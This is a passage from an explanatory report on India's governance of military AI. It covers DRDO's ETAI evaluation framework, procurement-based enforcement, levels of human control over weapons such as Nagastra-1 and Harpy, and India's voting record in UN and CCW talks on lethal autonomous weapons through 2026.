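The responsibility principle, one of the British ministry's five, requires a clear line of human responsibility for every AI system, with "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". None of ETAI's five principles names human responsibility or control. ETAI's unpublished criteria may cover them, perhaps by requiring a stop button under safety or a record of who approved what under transparency.

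The omission could matter a great deal because, on a plain reading, an autonomous gun could do well on all five principles and still fire without anyone's approval. Such a gun might identify its targets accurately in all weathers, resist deception, keep complete logs, make no more errors with one community than another and store no personal data.

A military AI system's design affects how much control its operator has over the decision to fire. A guard who has two seconds to approve each target, for example, has little real control. Evaluators can measure how long operators get, what they see and how often they catch the software's mistakes. DRDO could reply that ETAI is for testing machines, and that military doctrine and rules of engagement should settle who may authorise fire. That division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't put these measurements outside ETAI's scope.

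Test results may also end up deciding how much control people keep. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommends introducing military AI in stages. People first take an active part in the system's work, then supervise it and step in when necessary, and finally leave it largely to run on its own once there is enough confidence in its performance and safety. If the services adopted this plan, the level of reliability that counted as "enough" would in effect be a policy on human control, and the public could not read that policy if it came from ETAI.

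### Can ETAI bind anyone?

Gowri, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, an Indian think tank, credits India with building institutions and principles for governing defence AI but argues that it "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". The system relies on the internal practices of defence organisations rather than on legislation. Gowri argues that without explicit rules and statutory penalties, organisations can ignore the principles without consequences. The law firm JSA likewise lists a lack of legal enforceability, along with limited coordination, among the obstacles to putting India's policies into practice.

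In the launch statement, DRDO described ETAI as offering "a structured approach" but did not name any organisation that has to use it or any penalty for non-compliance.

The case for a statute is weaker. Gowri points to foreign models such as the EU's AI Act but acknowledges that they do not directly concern military AI. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The British directive is an internal policy too, and the ministry's staff have to follow it because their employer issued it.

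India could make ETAI binding in a similar way, or through its contracts. Gowri notes that an April 2024 revision extended the Defence Acquisition Procedure, the ministry's rulebook for buying equipment, to projects whose main product is AI. A contract for the fence cameras could set a maximum miss rate in fog and let the ministry withhold payment until the cameras met it. For most companies, this would be a more immediate threat than a statutory fine.

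In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) conclude that buying procedures can put principles into practice "only if deliberately structured to do so". The principles have to be in the requirements before the military invites bids, and the contract has to specify what the supplier must prove. The buyer must also be able to test suppliers' claims itself. Goussac and Boulanin urge governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, so that companies can design for them. A start-up that has seen only ETAI's five headings would have to guess what the ministry expects, unless the ministry shares the full text with bidders.

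India has had a good opportunity to link the ETAI framework to procurement. Its draft procurement procedure for 2026 includes changes to trials and quality assurance, according to Janes, and a clause requiring an ETAI assessment before acceptance would give the framework force without a new law. India could also use technical standards. Its standards body takes part in the international committee on AI standards, Gowri notes, and the defence ministry already adopts Indian civilian standards for military products.

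DRDO and the army both develop their own AI, and contract requirements do not cover systems that the government builds for itself. The only check on these systems is internal testing. DRDO would sometimes assess its own products under a framework that one of its laboratories wrote. It may do so honestly and well, but Gowri's criticism is strongest here. A modest remedy could be an order requiring a team from outside the project to assess each system and a named officer to sign off before the forces use it.

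### Evidence of use

India told a UN committee in October 2026 that its ETAI framework was built on principles including reliability and safety, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). Evidence that anyone has applied the framework to a weapon or surveillance system is much harder to find, and there is no readily available public record of a named system that evaluators have assessed, delayed or refused under it.

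The most informative remarks since the launch come from Chandrika Kaushik, a DRDO director general, who spoke to the news agency ANI at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In Asianet Newsable's *DRDO DG calls for indigenous AI, warns against foreign models in defence*, Kaushik describes ETAI as a way to build resilience into AI systems. DRDO had also developed separate guidelines for validating and verifying AI, which means checking that a system meets its specification and the user's needs. Kaushik added that DRDO was putting AI into almost every product for which it had data to analyse, and that AI was "going to the battlefield itself". If so, there should be many systems to assess, but Kaushik did not name any that had been assessed.

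The lack of examples is weak evidence that ETAI is unused, since armed forces rarely publish failed tests. But DRDO could release a yearly count of systems assessed, sent back and refused without helping an enemy. The HQ IDS agreement with Sarvam gives evaluators a pressing reason to apply the framework, because a flaw that the tests miss in the shared models could reach all three services.

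## What is India's policy on autonomy in weapons?

India does not appear to have published any directive on how much autonomy a weapon may have, though its forces may have a classified one. The United States has had a public directive since 2012. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development or fielding. Outsiders have to infer India's policy from its military doctrine, official statements, arms purchases and diplomacy.

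### Levels of human control

A weapon with a human "in the loop" needs a person to approve each attack. A weapon with a human "on the loop" attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human "out of the loop" operates without human involvement once it is running. The term lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) usually means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action, so it can cover the last two levels.

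States argued for years over a more exact definition. In September 2026, a group of 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is a non-binding first step towards possible treaty talks.

Speed is the main military reason for taking people out of the loop. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 4 km to a ship in about 13 seconds, which is too little time for an officer to approve each burst from a defensive gun. Controlling many weapons at once also limits the time for each decision. If one operator controls a swarm of 75 drones and each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator gets 7.5 requests a minute, or one every eight seconds. That operator is formally in the loop but will probably approve almost everything.

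The only Indian account of how the forces might move from one level to the next is a proposal by an analyst, Gowri, mentioned earlier in connection with ETAI. It moves in stages from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to a human out of the loop. The proposal is not government policy, and it covers AI applications in general rather than weapons specifically. Gowri takes the three stages from an article about managing company data. In the first stage, the human supplies training data and checks the model's outputs rather than deciding whether to fire.

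Gowri is also more cautious than the three stages suggest. Gowri singles out non-critical tasks, such as collating data, for automation, and favours human supervision combined with repeated assessment after deployment. For the assessment, Gowri cites a scheme from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, in which developers keep adding situations they had missed to the dataset once a system is in use. This would help with a surveillance camera, but with a weapon, developers would discover some of the missed situations because it had attacked the wrong people.

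### Doctrine and planning

In its 2018 Land Warfare Doctrine, the army listed AI and robotics among the technologies it wanted to adopt. Defence Forces Vision 2047, a long-range roadmap for all three services, describes a much more technological force by the centenary of independence. Neither document appears to contain a rule on who must approve an attack.

That is not very surprising, because both documents are mainly about what the forces should become and help planners decide what to buy. Rules of engagement would cover whether a gun may fire on its own at night, and armed forces normally keep those secret. The doctrine also predates the Defence AI Council, ETAI and nearly all of the army's drone swarms. Outsiders can conclude from this evidence only that the services want more autonomous systems and have not publicly ruled any out.

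### What officials say and what the forces use

Official remarks cover all three levels of control. At the 2022 launch, the ministry used "lethal autonomous weapons" as a product category, and Rajnath Singh spoke of weapons that can act without human control. Few governments have so freely used a term that campaigners apply to the weapons they want to ban. But the ministry's categories were loose (it listed a personnel chatbot under unmanned systems), so the label is poor evidence of what any product could do. In March 2026, ThePrint reported that India was developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, based on a parliamentary committee's report.

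The announcement of the Sarvam agreement in October 2026 has a different tone and describes humans as keeping oversight of operational decisions. This is the company's description of its work and does not bind the forces. "Oversight" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves every strike or that an officer watches a screen and can press a stop button.

The weapons themselves are more informative. Nagastra-1 is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area, dives onto a target and explodes. Economic Explosives, a company in Nagpur, makes it, and the army began to receive its first order of 480 in 2024. A human is fully in the loop, because an operator watches live video from the drone, picks the target and commits the drone to the dive. If no target turns up, the operator can call the drone back, and it lands by parachute.

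The reported range, however, is about 15 km under an operator's control and about 30 km in autonomous mode. In autonomous mode the drone presumably flies beyond its video link, so a person still chooses the coordinates it will strike beforehand but can no longer see what is there. At an assumed 100 km/h, a 30 km flight takes 18 minutes, long enough for a lorry to leave or a family to arrive. An operator can therefore have much less control over the same weapon when the target is farther away.

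Indian warships carry an older example, the AK-630, a Soviet-designed rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles at close range. In automatic mode, the system tracks the incoming missile by radar, aims and fires. The crew decide when to switch that mode on and can stop the gun, so they are on the loop. Few people object to this, because the gun fires at fast objects over open sea and only briefly.

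India has also reportedly bought the Israeli Harpy, which patrols an area and dives onto any enemy radar it detects transmitting. Operators choose the area and the type of radar signal, but nobody approves the particular radar. If the reports are right, India has owned a weapon that fits most definitions of LAWS since well before the ministry put the term on an exhibition list. These weapons differ from the ones that worry campaigners most, because a radar is a military object with a distinctive signal, whereas software that targets people has to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

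### From chairing the talks to voting against them

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. India has joined all five protocols. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

India played an important part in the early talks. Its ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the CCW's expert group on LAWS in 2017 and 2018, when the group drew up a list of possible guiding principles. The convention's members, including India, endorsed the final list of eleven in 2019. One of them is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". This is probably the closest India has come to a public commitment on human control, but it is political rather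 than legal. It is also compatible with all the weapons described above, since a commander who switches on an automatic gun is responsible for that decision.

Indian diplomats have nevertheless called a legally binding treaty premature. When supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2023, where no state has a veto, India was one of very few countries to vote against their resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

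| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | India | General Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | Against | 152, 4, 11 | Against |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | Abstained | 166, 3, 15 | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | For | 164, 6, 7 | Presumably for |

The mild 2023 text stressed the urgent need to address the challenges of autonomous weapons and requested a report from the Secretary-General on states' views. India, Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it in committee, according to the *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), while China and Israel abstained.

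A year later India abstained, as did China, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Poland, while Pakistan and the United States voted in favour (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). The resolution set up talks in New York in 2025 that were open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In its explanation, India (2024) objected to "parallel mandates and processes" that would duplicate the CCW's work. It also wanted more work on definitions first and voted against a paragraph containing what it called "contentious concepts" on which states did not agree.

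In November 2025 India voted in the First Committee for the draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The full Assembly voted less than four weeks later. The UN General Assembly's summary of that vote, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives only the totals, but India is unlikely to have changed its position in that time.

India moved from "no" to "yes" in two years, but the text seems to have changed more than India's policy did. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete its draft elements of an agreement with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). This sent the work back to the forum India prefers. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, then repeated almost word for word its statement from the year before about the CCW balancing "military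 necessity and humanitarian imperatives". It did not commit to a treaty in this explanation, and it praised the expert group for working on an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which means without deciding whether it will be binding.

Another resolution followed in October 2026. The total in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* does not show how India voted.

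India has been most consistent on human rights law. It voted against a paragraph mentioning it in 2024 and abstained on one in 2025. In a separate explanation on military AI, India (2025) rejected any duties under human rights law during armed conflict, including when armed forces use AI. It holds that international humanitarian law, the law of war, applies instead. This matters because human rights law is stricter about when a state may kill and gives victims' families more ways to demand an investigation. India's statement also leaves a gap, because humanitarian law does not cover police use of armed drones outside armed conflict.

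### Summit declarations and the Geneva exchanges

India has also mostly stayed out of voluntary declarations. It did not endorse the texts from the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and reportedly did not sign at the third, in Spain in February 2026. It also has not joined the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These texts have no legal force and their commitments are general, so signing them would have constrained India little. One plausible reason it has not signed is that it dislikes norms that a group of mostly Western states drafts and then asks others to sign.

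India's behaviour at the UN fits that explanation. It voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs, and it co-sponsored the first informal UN exchanges on the subject, held in Geneva in June 2026. Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament from the ruling party, told the First Committee about this in October, in the same statement that mentioned ETAI. According to IANS, the rest of the statement dealt with improvised bombs, mines and artificial limbs for victims, and included no position on a treaty for autonomous weapons.

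### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. According to Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations and asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting the negotiations.

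The Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, had been revising a draft "rolling text" of elements since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from it, and a year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight. A binding "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2:00 the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions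 had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the account of the outcome matches the news agencies'. The conference gave itself until 2028 to elaborate a possible accord, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Neither account mentions India, and both blame Russia and the United States. As a member, India must at least have let the decision pass. It had little reason to object, because the result closely matches what it had been asking for. The work stays in the CCW, the legal status of the outcome remains open, and India keeps its veto. India also did not have to lose any goodwill to get this.

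### India's case against a treaty now, and the replies

India most often argues that rules on autonomous weapons should be negotiated in the CCW because it includes the main military powers, and a treaty without them would bind only states that were unlikely to build such weapons anyway. India also argues that negotiating by consensus ensures that the rules take military needs into account.

Treaty supporters reply that consensus has produced very little. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained after the conference that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The November result strengthens the supporters' argument, since a majority wanted negotiations and could not get them,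 but it does not resolve India's point about who would join. A treaty with 130 members that left out Russia, the United States and China might still create a stigma, but it would not protect Indian soldiers from Chinese drones.

India also relies on existing humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Commanders have these duties whether they use autonomous weapons or artillery.

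Supporters of a treaty accept this but doubt that a commander can carry out those duties with a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended similar bans since 2021, along with limits on where and how long other autonomous weapons may operate.

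India's reliance on existing law has another weakness. The clearest treaty duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful is in Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and India has never joined that protocol. It may well review its weapons anyway, but it does not appear to have published a procedure. India could argue much more convincingly that existing law is enough if it showed how it applies that law to an autonomous weapon.

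The security argument is the strongest of the three. India has long, disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, and one of them, China, has a far larger drone industry. Giving up a useful weapon while China keeps it would put India at a military disadvantage. Since the early talks, Indian diplomats have also warned against rules that widen the technology gap between states, a natural worry for a country that spent decades outside the nuclear non-proliferation system.

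But this is only an argument against signing a bad treaty. India could still join negotiations, press for terms that bind China as well, and refuse to sign if it didn't get them. The 2025 resolution also mentions the danger that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups, which should concern India given its experience of terrorism.

India's record on landmines is probably the best guide to what limits on autonomous weapons it would accept. A mine is a crude autonomous weapon, since the victim sets it off and nobody decides to fire. India says it wants a world without anti-personnel mines, but it has not joined the 1997 treaty that bans them and abstains on the yearly resolution supporting it. It argues that it needs affordable alternatives first, and that the CCW's protocol on mines takes account of the needs of states with long borders. Under that protocol, India has stopped making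 mines that detectors cannot find. It also observes a moratorium on exports.

If India follows its approach to landmines, it might agree to technical limits on autonomous weapons, such as a way to deactivate them, and perhaps to export controls, while rejecting a ban. It may soon face the same choice as in 1997, when the states that banned landmines went outside the CCW to write their own treaty. Løvold argues that supporters of rules on autonomous weapons must now look outside the CCW too. India could stay out of such a treaty, as it did with mines, but it would then have no say in the wording and no veto.
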